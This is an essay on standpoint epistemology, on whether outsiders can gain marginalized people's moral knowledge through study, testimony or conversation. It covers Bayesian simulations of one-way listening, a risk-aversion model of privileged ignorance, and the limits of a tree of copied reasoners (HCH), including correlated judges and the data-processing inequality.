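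People on both sides of a moral dispute can check a claim more easily when they share some premises. Gibert had worried that there is no independent way to check whether somebody is good at recognizing sexism. Fraser answered with an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. To find out whether two books are the same size, you put them side by side, which works only if books don't change size when you carry them across the room. Nobody minds relying on this assumption, because everyone shares it. Moral checks can work in the same way. A feminist who said in the 1970s that sexual harassment was wrong could explain that it demeaned women at work. Many people who weren't feminists already believed that nobody should be demeaned at work, so they could test her claim against something they accepted. In a society with no idea of dignity or equality, people could only have deferred to her blindly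 or ignored her.

Such shared premises are one way to break the circle, and they don't require everyone to agree in the end. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* sets out conditions under which people can reasonably think they are better placed than their opponents on a disputed moral question. It replies to Sarah McGrath, who accepts that opponents of slavery such as William Wilberforce could reasonably think this, but denies that anyone in a present-day moral controversy can. The paper argues that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can. Wilberforce was a wealthy member of Parliament, so whatever advantage he had over the defenders of slavery didn't come from being enslaved.

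Sometimes the two sides share too few premises for either to check the other's claim. Pierson asked about transgender people who say that it demeans them to be kept off the sports teams of the gender they identify with, and about opponents who reply that they are confused about what gender is. Fraser agreed that this is such a case. She added that the same thing can happen in science, though less often, for instance between communities with wildly different ideas of mass.

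Janie and Elsabeth are in a different situation. Both presumably think a college should treat its students as equals, so Janie could test Elsabeth's complaint against a principle she already holds.

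## Arguments over whether outsiders can learn the same things

Suppose Janie takes Elsabeth's complaint seriously and spends ten years studying it. She reads building codes, court cases, histories of the disability movement and memoirs by wheelchair users. Elsabeth may still know something about the wrong that Janie doesn't, and philosophers disagree about whether Janie could ever learn it.

Some people think an outsider could learn the same things as Elsabeth, so they regard Elsabeth's advantage as contingent. Others think Elsabeth also has an in-principle advantage, which no amount of study would remove. The two sides agree on much of what an outsider can learn and mostly disagree about whether the rest matters.

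### The activist who has read everything

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who knows virtually everything science can tell her about color vision but has never seen red. Jackson thought she would learn something when she finally saw it, namely what seeing red is like. In 2023 Lidal Dror adapted the story to oppression. As Walter and Mossner describe his version, Jane is a white activist who knows all there is to know about anti-Black racism in the United States, short of what she would have to be Black to find out. She has mastered the statistics and the history, and has read Black people's autobiographies and letters. Dror's argument runs roughly like this:

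1. Jane knows every fact about anti-Black racism that people can learn without being Black.
2. Nearly all claims about how racism works are true or false because of how people are treated, not because of how anyone feels.
3. So learning how racism feels would rarely give Jane better grounds for such claims.
4. So Jane is at no serious disadvantage in understanding how racism works.

Dror concedes that Jane doesn't know important things about how oppression feels. He also allows an exception for claims that depend on feelings, such as whether a remark was hurtful. The person it hurt knows that first, but once she says so, Jane has the evidence too. According to Dror, what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, "rather than what exactly the hurt feels like". He thinks that historians and social scientists are in the best position to understand oppression, because they can study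 it systematically and living under it can be misleading.

This is convincing for many questions. A white economist with the right data can find out whether banks refuse mortgages to Black applicants more often than to white applicants with the same income, which a Black applicant can't learn from a single refusal. But in the story, Dror gives Jane her facts without explaining where they came from. Somebody had to notice them, and often Black people noticed them first and wrote them down. The story makes it plausible that outsiders can learn such facts from others, but not that they would have discovered them alone.

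Dror's conclusion is also about how racism works. The question of how bad racism is depends much more on feelings than the mortgage question does, so his "how much" covers very different questions. A nurse who has never had a kidney stone can learn that patients rate the pain at nine out of ten, and can treat them accordingly. That seems to support Dror, but the nurse has to interpret the nine by comparison with her own pains, and she may place it too low if her worst was a toothache. Similarly, Jane may know that her Black friends count being stopped by the police among their worst experiences, and still imagine it as a worse version of her own speeding ticket.

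Michael Hannon, who defended a similar view in 2025, thinks that reading can supply some of the feeling too. Walter and Mossner quote his suggestion that people can step partway into other lives through books such as *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, and that the effect sometimes rivals first-hand experience. It's an odd choice, since Harriet Beecher Stowe was a white woman who had never been enslaved. If she managed to convey what slavery was like, an outsider must have been able to learn it, which supports Hannon's view. But many Black readers later objected to the book's meek, long-suffering hero, and his name became an insult. Her white readers could have been deeply moved and still have come away with a distorted picture.

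### Whether a standpoint requires the matching position

Dror's argument is about one exceptionally well-informed person. Tilton is more concerned with what standpoint theorists have committed themselves to, sometimes unintentionally. She rejects the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis, which rests on the premises that only marginalized people can achieve the matching standpoint and that people without it face strong, substantive limits on what they can know.

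A limit is strong if people can't escape it, and substantive if it keeps them from knowing something important. The thesis follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Sharon Crasnow, for one, says outright that a marginalized position is necessary for whatever privilege a standpoint brings. Tilton thinks it is understandable that theorists reached this view, because they wanted to deny that marginalization is enough to make someone wise and ended up saying it is necessary instead.

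The thesis has affected what people are willing to write. In *Down Girl*, the philosopher Kate Manne set out to explain how misogyny keeps all women in their place, but concentrated on straight, white, cis women. She said that her own privileged position limited her, and that she would inevitably make a mess of it if she tried to write about other women.

Tilton's main evidence against the thesis is a comparison between two white feminists of the 1970s. In *Against Our Will* (1975), Susan Brownmiller argued that rape is a means of social control and not just random violence, but she also tended to invoke the myth that Black men are especially likely to rape. Angela Davis, who is Black, pointed out that this myth harms Black women too. The idea that Black men have uncontrollable sexual urges has always gone together with the idea that Black women are promiscuous, which makes people less likely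 to believe Black women who report a rape. Gerda Lerner, who was white like Brownmiller, had already described the same pair of myths in 1972, which suggests that being white didn't prevent Brownmiller from seeing the connection.

Lerner is one counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim that white people can't understand such things, but her case doesn't show that she could have understood them without Black women. In the passage Tilton quotes, Lerner says that Black women saw the connection very clearly and were among the first to fight lynching. Her book was a documentary history of Black women in America, so she had read a great deal of what they wrote.

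Tilton accepts this dependence. She thinks marginalized people have better evidence and stronger incentives, and also experience friction between what they know about themselves and other people's demeaning images of them. Dominant people experience little of this friction, so they have to start from other people's experiences.

Quill Kukla also avoids the strong thesis, but does so by keeping the link with social position and making the advantage smaller. In an example that could describe Elsabeth, disabled people know from moving their own bodies through a building how its design limits them, and Kukla thinks nobody can learn this just from hearing about it. Tilton agrees that the difference is real, but she calls it a difference in perspective rather than a standpoint, because people gain such a perspective with almost no work. She also objects that Kukla's account gives marginalization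 no special role, since a mechanic's experience with cars gives him the same sort of advantage. This is partly a disagreement about how to use the word "standpoint". Whatever we call Elsabeth's bodily knowledge, Janie needs to find out whether having it would change her view of what the college owes Elsabeth.

Even the optimists think outsiders can easily fool themselves. Mariana Ortega describes a "loving, knowing ignorance" among white feminists who read and cite women of color, wish them well, and misunderstand them without realizing it. Her remedy is María Lugones's idea of "world-traveling", which means learning other people's language, taking part in what they do and listening closely to how they interpret their lives. Few people have the time for this. Tilton replies that a standpoint doesn't require seeing through someone else's eyes, and that people can achieve one to varying degrees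 by reading, questioning stereotypes and talking with the people concerned. But she grants that meeting those people lets an outsider check her ideas in a way that reading alone doesn't. A white feminist who only read would have no way of telling whether she had understood, like Lerner, or misunderstood, like Brownmiller.

Toole explains more fully how an outsider might do the work by comparing consciousness-raising to an expert's training. A patient with a flushed face, a fast heartbeat and anxiety may believe he is having panic attacks, while his doctor infers high blood pressure from the same symptoms. Training has given the doctor finer concepts and better habits of inference, and Toole thinks consciousness-raising does the same for people learning to recognize oppression. Someone who has learned the concept of colorism will start to notice that light-skinned Black actresses get more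 roles and appear on more magazine covers than dark-skinned ones. Since outsiders can learn the concepts and habits too, she concludes that being marginalized is neither necessary nor sufficient for achieving a standpoint.

An oncologist needn't have had cancer, so the comparison suggests that outsiders could learn how an injustice works. It is less useful for showing that they could learn how much the injustice matters. The oncologist knows better than her patient how far another round of chemotherapy is likely to shrink the tumor, but the patient may know better whether two more months of life are worth the nausea. Medical training also differs in that students take exams and doctors find out whether their patients recover. Toole admits that standpoint theorists have trouble saying who has achieved a standpoint, and without some test neither teachers nor students can tell whether the training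 has worked.

It's also unclear how much of the training Janie could do. She could listen to a group of disabled students compare their experiences, but she would have no such experiences of her own to add. Toole grants that people like her may never experience oppression themselves, though they can get evidence of it from testimony and observation.

### What victims understand

The philosopher L. A. Paul gave a general reason to think that Janie would be missing something. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argued that some experiences teach people what they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change who they take themselves to be. Examples include having a first child and suffering a horrific attack. Paul's claim is about kinds of experience. Her point is that a person who has never been attacked doesn't know what being attacked is like, not the trivial one that no two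 attacks are exactly alike.

Dror can accept all of this because he already grants that Jane doesn't know how racism feels. To threaten his view, a critic has to connect how a wrong feels with what makes it wrong.

Daniel Vanello attempts this in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*. His main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University. (The story comes from a memoir by Brownmiller.) An eminent scientist at the lab would brush against Wood's breasts while reaching for papers, and after a Christmas party he cornered her in the elevator and kissed her. She started taking the stairs. She developed back and neck pain, and her thumb went numb. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and quit. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an investigator asked why she had left after eight years. She was too ashamed to describe what had happened, and had no term for it,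 so she said that her reasons were personal. The office turned her down. Vanello argues from cases like hers:

1. People who suffer a serious wrong have to make sense of it as part of their own life story, and doing so is painful.
2. That pain is part of what makes the wrong wrong.
3. Only people who have been through it fully understand what enduring that pain is like.
4. So they understand part of the wrongness in a way that others can't.

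Vanello thinks this explains why a historian's account of the Holocaust can't simply replace a survivor's. The historian can explain how the Holocaust grew out of antisemitism that was already widespread in Europe, while the survivor can explain what it means to live the rest of one's life as someone who was in the camps, and forcing people to lead such lives was part of the evil. Vanello doesn't claim that survivors know more than historians overall. He also quotes Avishai Margalit's remark that survivors are equally qualified to attest to their suffering but far from equal in their ability to explain it to others.

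He replies to Dror that feelings and facts are harder to separate than the story of Jane suggests. Wood could do more than sense that something was wrong, as a smoke alarm does. She could also ask whether her distress was justified, and to answer that she would have had to point to what the scientist did, such as cornering her. Working out why she felt as she did would have been part of working out what was wrong with his behavior. A friend could have helped her, but wouldn't have had to fit the events into her own life.

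Vanello accepts that outsiders can justify their beliefs about harassment, spot subtle cases and recognize it in new settings, and that victims can train them to do all three. He also claims that victims have special insight only into particular wrongs, not into morality as a whole, which is a much narrower advantage than the one Dular defends.

The argument is weakest where it moves from knowledge of the pain to knowledge of the wrong. A judge who has never suffered torture knows that the pain is a large part of what makes torture wrong. She lacks a vivid sense of that pain, but it isn't obvious that she is ignorant of any part of what makes torture wrong. The lack matters morally only if a vivid sense of the pain would change her judgments, perhaps by making her less ready to accept excuses from torturers. It may well do so, but that claim needs separate evidence.

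Vanello's account also fits some lives better than others. Wood had a settled sense of herself before the harassment, and then had to rebuild it. If Elsabeth has used a wheelchair since she was two, she has no earlier story about herself for the missing door buttons to disrupt. A rich man who has survived a kidnapping fits the account, although he isn't subordinated. Vanello has described an advantage that victims have, and victims don't always occupy the social positions that standpoint theorists write about.

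### Feeling the ice crack

Walter and Mossner defend a stronger claim, that some knowledge of oppression is irreducibly affective, meaning that nobody can have it without the feelings. They borrow Peter Goldie's example of a man who works out from the temperature and the thickness of the ice that a frozen lake is dangerous. Then he slips, hears the ice crack and is afraid. He hasn't learned of any new danger, but Goldie thinks he now understands the same danger in a completely new way, as when you suddenly see the hidden shape in a drawing. On this view, Jane knows about racism the way the man knew about the ice before he slipped.

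Walter and Mossner also cite Imke von Maur's example of someone who has studied the refugee crisis in detail and judges it horrifying, but isn't moved by it. Von Maur thinks such a person hasn't fully understood the horror. That's plausible, but Jane is different because, as Walter and Mossner acknowledge, she can feel indignation and shame, which can drive her to find evidence and to act. They also grant that knowledge with feeling might differ from knowledge without it but be no better, and that Jane might get the right feelings without being Black.

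They therefore add an argument about recognizing new cases:

1. No list of observable features picks out all and only the cases of sexual harassment.
2. People who have lived with harassment recognize it as a whole, from the atmosphere and many small cues at once.
3. People who haven't must use a mental checklist, which they extend one case at a time as others tell them more.
4. So they will keep missing or misjudging cases, however long the checklist gets.

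In support of the claim about features, Walter and Mossner note that the same comment or touch can be harassment or flirtation, depending on how the recipient experiences it. European Union law, for instance, counts sexual behavior as harassment only if it is intimidating, degrading, offensive or the like. They use the same point to answer Dror's premise that such claims are true because of how people are treated, not how they feel. They agree with him that feeling oppressed doesn't make a person oppressed, but argue that feelings help determine whether certain treatment was oppressive.

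They then describe an eager learner who has heard that groping, catcalling and standing too close are typically harassment. He sees a man look at a woman's chest for a moment too long, and adds that to his checklist. Next he overhears a man telling a woman to use her nice smile more often. The following day, at a team lunch, a senior woman puts her hand on a junior colleague's arm and says, loudly enough for others to hear, that with lips like hers she could get away with anything. Nobody laughs or reports it, and he can't tell from his checklist whether it was harassment.

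But people can also learn without a checklist. Dermatologists learn to recognize melanomas that don't match any textbook list by looking at thousands of examples and having colleagues correct them, and they needn't have had a melanoma. An outsider could learn to recognize harassment in much the same way, by noticing forced smiles and sudden silences and finding out afterwards what they meant. He might always be slower and make more mistakes than someone who has lived with harassment, but Dror and Tilton can accept a difference of degree. Walter and Mossner also allow that marginalized people may disagree with one another about whether a given remark was a microaggression (a small, often unintended slight against members of a group). If so, lived experience doesn't settle hard cases either, and the remark at the lunch may be one of them.

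Another of their examples has a similar weakness. It comes from an earlier paper by Toole, who was then less optimistic about what outsiders can learn. Moira, who is Black, and June, who is white, hear that Black women from a poor neighborhood have accused a white police officer of rape. Moira believes the women, and June assumes that they are lying. Toole wrote that Moira, unlike June, can know that other Black women might not report such a rape because they fear nobody would believe them. Moira is certainly more likely to think of this, but it can be explained in a sentence, and white readers of Toole's paper can understand it, so June could too.

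Walter and Mossner make a stronger argument about how outsiders depend on other people. If mathematicians stopped sharing their results, Jane could in principle prove the theorems herself. If everyone who had heard ice crack stopped talking about it, she could go to a frozen lake and listen. But if Black people stopped telling her about racism, she couldn't discover what she was missing by thinking hard or by going to live as a Black woman.

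Dror thinks that outsiders can get close to the relevant experiences by joining picket lines, volunteering with organizations that help vulnerable women, or working for racial justice. Walter and Mossner reply that a man who volunteers at a rape crisis hotline still doesn't live under the threat of rape himself. They cite Julia Serano, who wrote that before she transitioned, she had not fully appreciated what being sexualized meant.

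Martina Fürst suggests that imagination can make up part of the difference. "Gold Standard" knowledge of an experience requires having had it, but people can get "Silver Standard" knowledge by imagining it from a similar enough experience of their own. For example, a woman who has found that people doubt her word because she is a woman can use that to imagine how it feels to be an asylum seeker whom officials don't believe. Walter and Mossner object that Fürst's examples all start from some other experience of oppression, which a well-off, able-bodied white man may not have. They also doubt that people can simply add such experiences together. A Black man knows what it is like when white people stare at him, but he can't add gender to that and know what his wife goes through. These are fair objections to the idea that imagination could give Gold Standard knowledge, but they leave plenty of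 room for Silver Standard knowledge, such as what Janie would learn about getting through doors from a semester on crutches.

Even if outsiders must rely on testimony, this needn't be a serious problem for people who can ask others, though it would be for copies of one person with nobody else to consult. Hannon argues that the strong view is obviously false if it means that outsiders can't learn anything that marginalized people know, and trivially true if it means only that they can't learn everything, because nobody ever completely grasps another person's perspective. Walter and Mossner answer that their claim is more specific. Nobody can share a mathematician's whole perspective, but people can still learn mathematics, whereas people who have never lived with harassment will misapply the concept of harassment. This answer works only if they do misapply it, and keep doing so after good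 training. That is an empirical claim, and philosophers can't establish it with a thought experiment.

Part of the resistance to the strong view is political. Tilton and Dror worry that it gives dominant people an excuse, since nobody can blame them for not knowing what they couldn't have known. Walter and Mossner rightly reply that the possibility of misuse doesn't make a claim false. They add that we can still blame dominant people for not trying, because they can learn so much.

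Walter and Mossner also think that the two views differ very little in practice, and they have some support. Dror says that catching up may take so much time and work that people have a reasonable excuse for failing to do it, and Hannon thinks it reasonable for outsiders to defer to marginalized people about oppression. Walter and Mossner also quote Tilton as saying that achieving a standpoint may not be feasible for most dominant people. This is a little unfair to her, because she raises it as a worry and answers that people can achieve a standpoint by degrees and that many dominant people have the time to talk and work with people unlike themselves.

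### Learning by being told

Outsiders may be able to gain moral knowledge from testimony instead of experience. If Elsabeth knows that the college wrongs her, and Janie has good reason to trust her about it, Janie can learn it from her, just as she might learn a friend's birthday by being told. Karen Jones argued in 1999 that people can get moral knowledge this way. Someone who judges a certain kind of moral question poorly may have good reason to rely on someone who judges it better.

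Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, discusses David Borman's version of this. Borman thinks that each of us is best placed to understand our own experiences and interests, so we should accept "first-personal" moral testimony, such as "that's demeaning to me", from people whose experiences differ from ours. He concludes that people have to deliberate about morality together, rather than through solitary thought experiments. Borman's rule seems right about experiences and interests, but "demeaning" also expresses a moral judgment, and people can get that wrong about themselves. Walter and Mossner imagine white supremacists who refuse to use integrated schools and feel excluded and ridiculed as a result. They may be sincere about how they feel, but nobody has to accept their view that the rest of society is wronging them.

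Pearlman and Williams more cautiously propose a duty to defer to marginalized people who testify about harms they have experienced, though other considerations can override it. The duty covers action as well as belief. If Janie doubts Elsabeth's complaint, she may still be obliged to act on it. This makes good sense when acting takes little effort or money and ignoring a true complaint would be bad, as with door buttons.

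But a person can know that something is wrong without understanding why. The philosopher Alison Hills, whose view Vanello summarizes, says moral understanding is grasping how a moral claim relates to the reasons that make it true. Someone who has it can explain the claim and work with the reasons herself. Suppose Janie has only Elsabeth's word that the college wrongs Elsabeth by not installing door buttons. Janie would have no idea whether the college also wrongs Elsabeth by not putting an elevator in the bell tower, which visitors climb once a year for the view. If she understood that the missing buttons make a student's education depend on the goodwill of strangers, she could begin to see how the tower is different.

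On Vanello's reading of Hills, Janie wouldn't need Elsabeth's experience to get from knowledge to understanding. She would need only the relevant facts and the ability to reason with them. Paulina Sliwa objects that people don't always need to reason. Her example is George Orwell, who described watching a hanging and suddenly seeing the "unspeakable wrongness" of it. But Orwell was a bystander, so he didn't need to be the victim to see this either. Vanello thinks an outsider could satisfy both Hills's and Sliwa's accounts and still not know what it is like to live with having been wronged.

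Dishaw (2023), in *Solidarity and the Work of Moral Understanding*, adds that moral understanding matters for people's relations with one another, as well as reflecting well on whoever has it. Elsabeth might well want Janie to see for herself why the doors matter, rather than just take Elsabeth's word for it.

Jennifer Lackey argues that outsiders have a third option besides finding out for themselves and deferring. They can get "secondhand moral knowledge" from conversations in which both people contribute to an account of what happened and both learn from it. Larson (2026), in *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?*, uses this idea to argue that allies can achieve a standpoint. Larson defines allies as privileged people who talk with and listen to members of an oppressed group, have a critical consciousness of its oppression, and therefore act to improve the group's position. In Larson's view,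 they can thereby gain knowledge with the same content as the group's firsthand knowledge. This contradicts Walter and Mossner, who take Goldie's example of the man on the ice to show that feeling changes the content of what a person knows.

Larson's conclusion follows rather too easily, because if someone has to be critically conscious to count as an ally, then allies have by definition done most of what achieving a standpoint requires. The difficult question is how an outsider becomes such an ally. Larson also sets a low bar for critical consciousness, which requires only learning that a group is oppressed, and Janie could learn that by reading a newspaper.

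Still, conversation has an advantage over reading, whether or not it gives people knowledge with the same content. Suppose that after her ten years of study Janie proposes that the college pay somebody to open the doors on Elsabeth's floor. This would end the waiting and Elsabeth's dependence on other people's goodwill, which Janie has learned to see as the main complaint. Elsabeth replies that she still couldn't leave a classroom in tears without somebody watching. Janie had never thought of that, and she couldn't have learned from her books that her proposal had missed it.

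## Mathematical models of ignored groups and of copied judges

Janie learned what was wrong with her proposal by asking Elsabeth about it. Often only one side listens. Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, cites a law professor who had counted more than ten times when her colleagues ignored something she said and then welcomed it when a man repeated it. People in her position usually can't safely ignore those colleagues in return. This is unfair to her, but she may end up knowing more than they do as a result.

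### When only one side listens

Standpoint theorists usually attribute oppressed people's epistemic advantage to better evidence and stronger incentives. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) also mentions their contact with one another as a source. Wu's paper, which is also the first chapter of the dissertation *Those Who Know Better* (2023), uses computer simulations of groups of learners to test whether being ignored could be enough to produce such an advantage. The learners reason equally well and want the same thing, and differ only in whose evidence they count.

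They have to find out which of two options is better. The options could be two explanations of why a company keeps hiring people from one social group, but two drugs make a simpler example. Every doctor knows that the old drug works half the time. The new drug works either 60 percent or 40 percent of the time, and the doctors don't know which. In fact it's 60 percent. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better. Then they go through the same round again and again:

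1. Doctors whose belief is above 0.5 prescribe the new drug, and the rest prescribe the old one.
2. All the doctors report their results.
3. Doctors in the marginalized group revise their beliefs in light of every report. Doctors in the dominant group count only the reports from their own group.

They revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If a doctor's belief is h and a patient recovers on the new drug, the doctor's belief becomes

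0.6h / (0.6h + 0.4(1 − h)).

If the patient doesn't recover, 0.6 and 0.4 change places. Results with the old drug make no difference, because they are equally likely whether the new drug is better or worse.

Suppose there are three doctors, the smallest community Wu simulated. Dan and Doug belong to the dominant group, and their confidence in the new drug starts at 0.6 and 0.4. Maya belongs to the marginalized group and starts at 0.7. Each treats one patient. Dan and Maya prescribe the new drug, and Maya's patient recovers but Dan's doesn't. Dan and Doug count only Dan's failure, so Dan drops to 0.5 and Doug to about 0.31. Neither will prescribe the new drug again, and since they ignore Maya, nothing can change their minds. Maya counts both results, which cancel out, so she stays at 0.7 and keeps prescribing the drug. She could still see enough failures to give up, but she has about a 70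 percent chance of becoming convinced of the truth. If Dan and Doug had counted her success, they would have stayed at 0.6 and 0.4, and Dan would have kept prescribing the drug too.

The opposite split can't last, because if Maya had given up on the new drug while Dan was still prescribing it successfully, she would see his results and change her mind. So whenever the two groups permanently disagree, the marginalized group is right. Wu ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with between 3 and 18 learners, and the marginalized group reached the truth more often than the dominant group in every combination. It also did so sooner. The community as a whole did worse than one in which everyone counted everyone's evidence.

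More surprisingly, the marginalized group usually did better than the members of that fairer community, even though they had no more reports to learn from. Suppose Maya has a run of bad luck with the new drug. If Dan is listening to her, he may give up when she does, and then nobody will discover that the drug is better. If he ignores her, he may keep prescribing it, and his results can persuade her to try it again. This is a case of the "Zollman effect", named after the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who found that communities with fewer lines of communication learned more slowly but reached the truth more often.

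Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the effect appears only when learning is especially hard. Zollman had given his two options success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. When Rosenstock and colleagues made the better option even slightly better, the effect often vanished, and a sparse network was just slower. The effect also required small communities and small batches of data. Similarly, in Wu's model, the marginalized group's lead over the fairer community became unreliable when learners solved the problem within about three rounds. Wu's learners also made at most 20 trials each per round, whereas Rosenstock and colleagues tried up to 6,000. These results therefore don't justify concluding that ignoring people generally makes them wiser than listening to them would.

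The marginalized group's lead over the dominant group depends on exactly how the dominant group treats the evidence, but not on the problem being hard. In one variation, Dan and Doug discount Maya's reports, as people do with a source they half trust, but don't ignore them. Enough successes from Maya will eventually persuade the men, so both groups always end up believing the same thing, and the marginalized group only gets there faster. In another variation, people mostly have contact with members of their own group. The marginalized group still reaches the truth more often, but it is generally slower if its members have no more contacts than the dominant group's members.

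The marginalized group must also be able to see the dominant group's evidence. Zollman, replying to Wu in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, points out that the model doesn't apply to a group that is shut out of education and may never see that evidence. Wu agrees that two groups that learn separately get no such benefit and that the smaller one may well do worse.

Wu also notes that the same model describes scientists in industry who read academics' papers but keep their own results secret. They have Maya's advantage, though nobody is oppressing them. The model helps explain how the domestic workers Collins wrote about could know more than employers who talked in front of them and ignored their views. But it attributes their advantage to the one-way flow of evidence, not to hardship. The advantage is therefore contingent, and Dan could remove it by reading Maya's reports. It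 is also an advantage in finding out what works, since nobody in the model has to judge how bad anything is.

### When it pays not to know

Dan loses something and gains nothing by ignoring Maya. By contrast, Kinney and Bright's *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* describes someone who has a good reason, from his own point of view, to refuse free information about his privilege.

John, a white man, is about to take a train. A ticket costs $50. He could use his absent roommate's pass instead, but if a conductor looks at it closely, John will have to pay a $250 fine. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that conductors go easy on white passengers. If they do, the chance of a close look is 10 percent, and otherwise it's 50 percent. The overall chance is 42 percent, so using the pass would cost him $105 on average, and he decides to buy a ticket.

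Now suppose somebody offers to tell him whether the conductors are biased. If they are, he'll use the pass, at an average cost of $25. If they aren't, he'll buy a ticket. So his average cost if he finds out is

0.2 × $25 + 0.8 × $50 = $45,

which is $5 less than the ticket. John should be willing to pay up to $5 for the information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people who maximize expected value never have a reason to turn down free information.

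But many people dislike risk, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory on which this can be rational. On her theory, John starts with the worst thing that could happen and adds the value of each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on how likely he is to do at least that well. For a cautious person, the weight is smaller than the probability. Kinney and Bright use the square of the probability. If John finds out about the conductors, there is a 2 percent chance that he'll trust in their bias and be fined anyway. There is an 80 percent chance that he'll buy a ticket and an 18 percent chance that he'll travel free. The value to him of finding out is therefore

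−250 + 0.98² × 200 + 0.18² × 50 = −56.30.

Buying a ticket without finding out is worth −50. So John would pay up to $6.30 not to be told.

Kelly, a person of color with the same attitude to risk, may have no such reason. Whether or not conductors are biased, they are likely enough to look closely at her pass that she would buy a ticket. Learning about their bias wouldn't change her choice, so she can safely accept the information. In a less artificial example from Kinney and Bright, a white middle-class teenager who hopes to go to a good college may prefer not to know how rarely the police search people like him, even if he has no ill will toward Black people, because he might start carrying drugs if he knew.

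Kinney and Bright conclude that campaigns to inform privileged people may achieve little, and recommend direct redistribution instead. They present the model as a possible explanation of privileged people's ignorance. It requires that privileged people be cautious in choices like John's and overestimate their own risks. There is some evidence that people who haven't broken the law overestimate the chance of bad consequences if they do, but Kinney and Bright know of no study of whether this is more pronounced in privileged groups. Their explanation fails for openly segregated societies, where everyone already knows whom the rules favor.

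The result is sensitive to the numbers as well. Yong, in *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance*, keeps the payoffs but supposes that John isn't sure he'll ever face the choice. If the chance that he will is c, the value of finding out minus the value of not finding out comes to

10c − 16.3c².

This is positive until c reaches about 0.61, so if John thinks he has an even chance of facing the choice, he would want the information. If he initially thinks bias is as likely as not, the threshold rises to about 0.73. If he is only slightly cautious, for example raising the probabilities to the power of 1.1 instead of squaring them, he wants to know even when he is certain to face the choice. Yong therefore suggests teaching people about their privilege early, or through games, when they aren't thinking about what they might do with the information.

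The example shows that someone can be rational and still refuse free information, though nobody knows how many people are in John's position. It still complicates the optimists' view of outsiders, because Dror's activist has learned every fact that an outsider can learn, while real outsiders sometimes have reasons not to. A copy of John in a tree has no train to catch, so he has no such reason to refuse information, but he can consult only what John let himself learn before he was copied.

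### A thousand copies with one blind spot

Dan could have listened to Maya, but the copies in a tree can listen only to each other. Consulting more copies corrects some errors but not others.

Suppose a thousand Janies each guess how many minutes a week Elsabeth spends waiting at doors, and the Janie at the top averages their guesses. One copy forgets Fridays and another counts a door twice, but slips like these mostly cancel out. If every Janie assumes that somebody will come along within a minute, because somebody always does on the busy corridors she uses, the average will be much too low, and asking another thousand copies won't change it.

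Statisticians have a formula for how much a crowd of judges is worth when their errors are related. Let n be the number of judges, σ² the variance of each judge's error, and r the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of the error in their average is then

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If the judges were independent, r would be 0 and this would shrink to σ²/n. So n related judges are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, namely

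n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the effective number of judges. For 1,000 judges, it is about 91 if the correlation r is 0.01, about 5 if r is 0.2, and exactly 1 if r is 1. Adding more judges soon stops helping because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 when r is 0.2.

Exact copies of Janie, asked the same question in the same state of mind, would all give the same answer, so r would be 1. Copies who had different notes, or who reached the question by different routes, might make somewhat different mistakes. But a thousand different students who all walk to class might share Janie's assumption about the doors, and then their correlation would also be high. A crowd is better than a tree only if its members make different mistakes. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) gives this as one reason to want people from different social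 positions in a group. Such a group is less likely to accept an unjustified assumption without noticing, and open criticism tends to make it slower to agree but more reliable.

Voting on a yes-or-no question has the same weakness. Suppose the right answer turns on one consideration, and there is a probability of 0.3 that it is something Janie would never think of. In that case all her copies miss it and answer wrongly. If they do think of it, each copy has a 0.8 chance of answering correctly, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is therefore

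0.7 × (the chance that the majority is right, given that they thought of it).

The second factor can't be more than 1, so no number of votes can raise the result above 0.7. In a group of different people, each person instead has a separate 0.3 chance of missing the consideration. Individually they are no better than Janie, since each is right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

| Number of voters | Chance that a majority of copies is right | Chance that a majority of independent people is right |
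|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 101 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 1,001 | 0.70 | more than 0.99 |

In small groups the copies do slightly better, because when one of them thinks of the consideration, they all do. But as groups grow, the copies soon level off at 0.7, while the independent people get close to certainty. Real people are never completely independent, so the last column overstates how well they would do.

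A vote can also fail to use what people know. If Elsabeth is the only one of 101 voters who has thought about the doors, she will probably lose 100 to 1. She can change the result only by telling the others, and only if they listen, as Dan and Doug did not.

HCH doesn't have to rely on votes. The copies can also divide a question up, as Janie's did with the route to class, and this can reduce the chance of missing something. So the 0.3 has to be the chance that they would still miss something after dividing the question up. Nobody knows the true figure, and it would surely vary from question to question.

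### What a closed tree can't find out

A tree might miss something because none of its copies thinks of it, as with the doors, or because it lacks the information. In the second case, thinking longer or more carefully won't help. A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this precise.

The theorem is about mutual information. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is how much learning Y would reduce your uncertainty about X on average. Researchers measure it in bits, where one bit is what you learn by seeing how a fair coin landed. For the tree, let:

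- W be some fact about the outside world.
- T be everything in the template's mind at the time of copying.
- Q be the question, with any material that somebody has attached to it.
- A be the tree's answer.

Call the tree closed if the copies have only T and Q to go on, apart perhaps from coin tosses that have nothing to do with W. For a closed tree,

I(W; A) ≤ I(W; T, Q).

The answer A carries no more information about the outside fact W than the template T and the question Q together already did. The copies produced A from T and Q alone, so somebody who already had T and Q would learn nothing more about W from A. This means that T, Q and A together carry exactly as much information about W as T and Q do, and A by itself can't carry more than all three.

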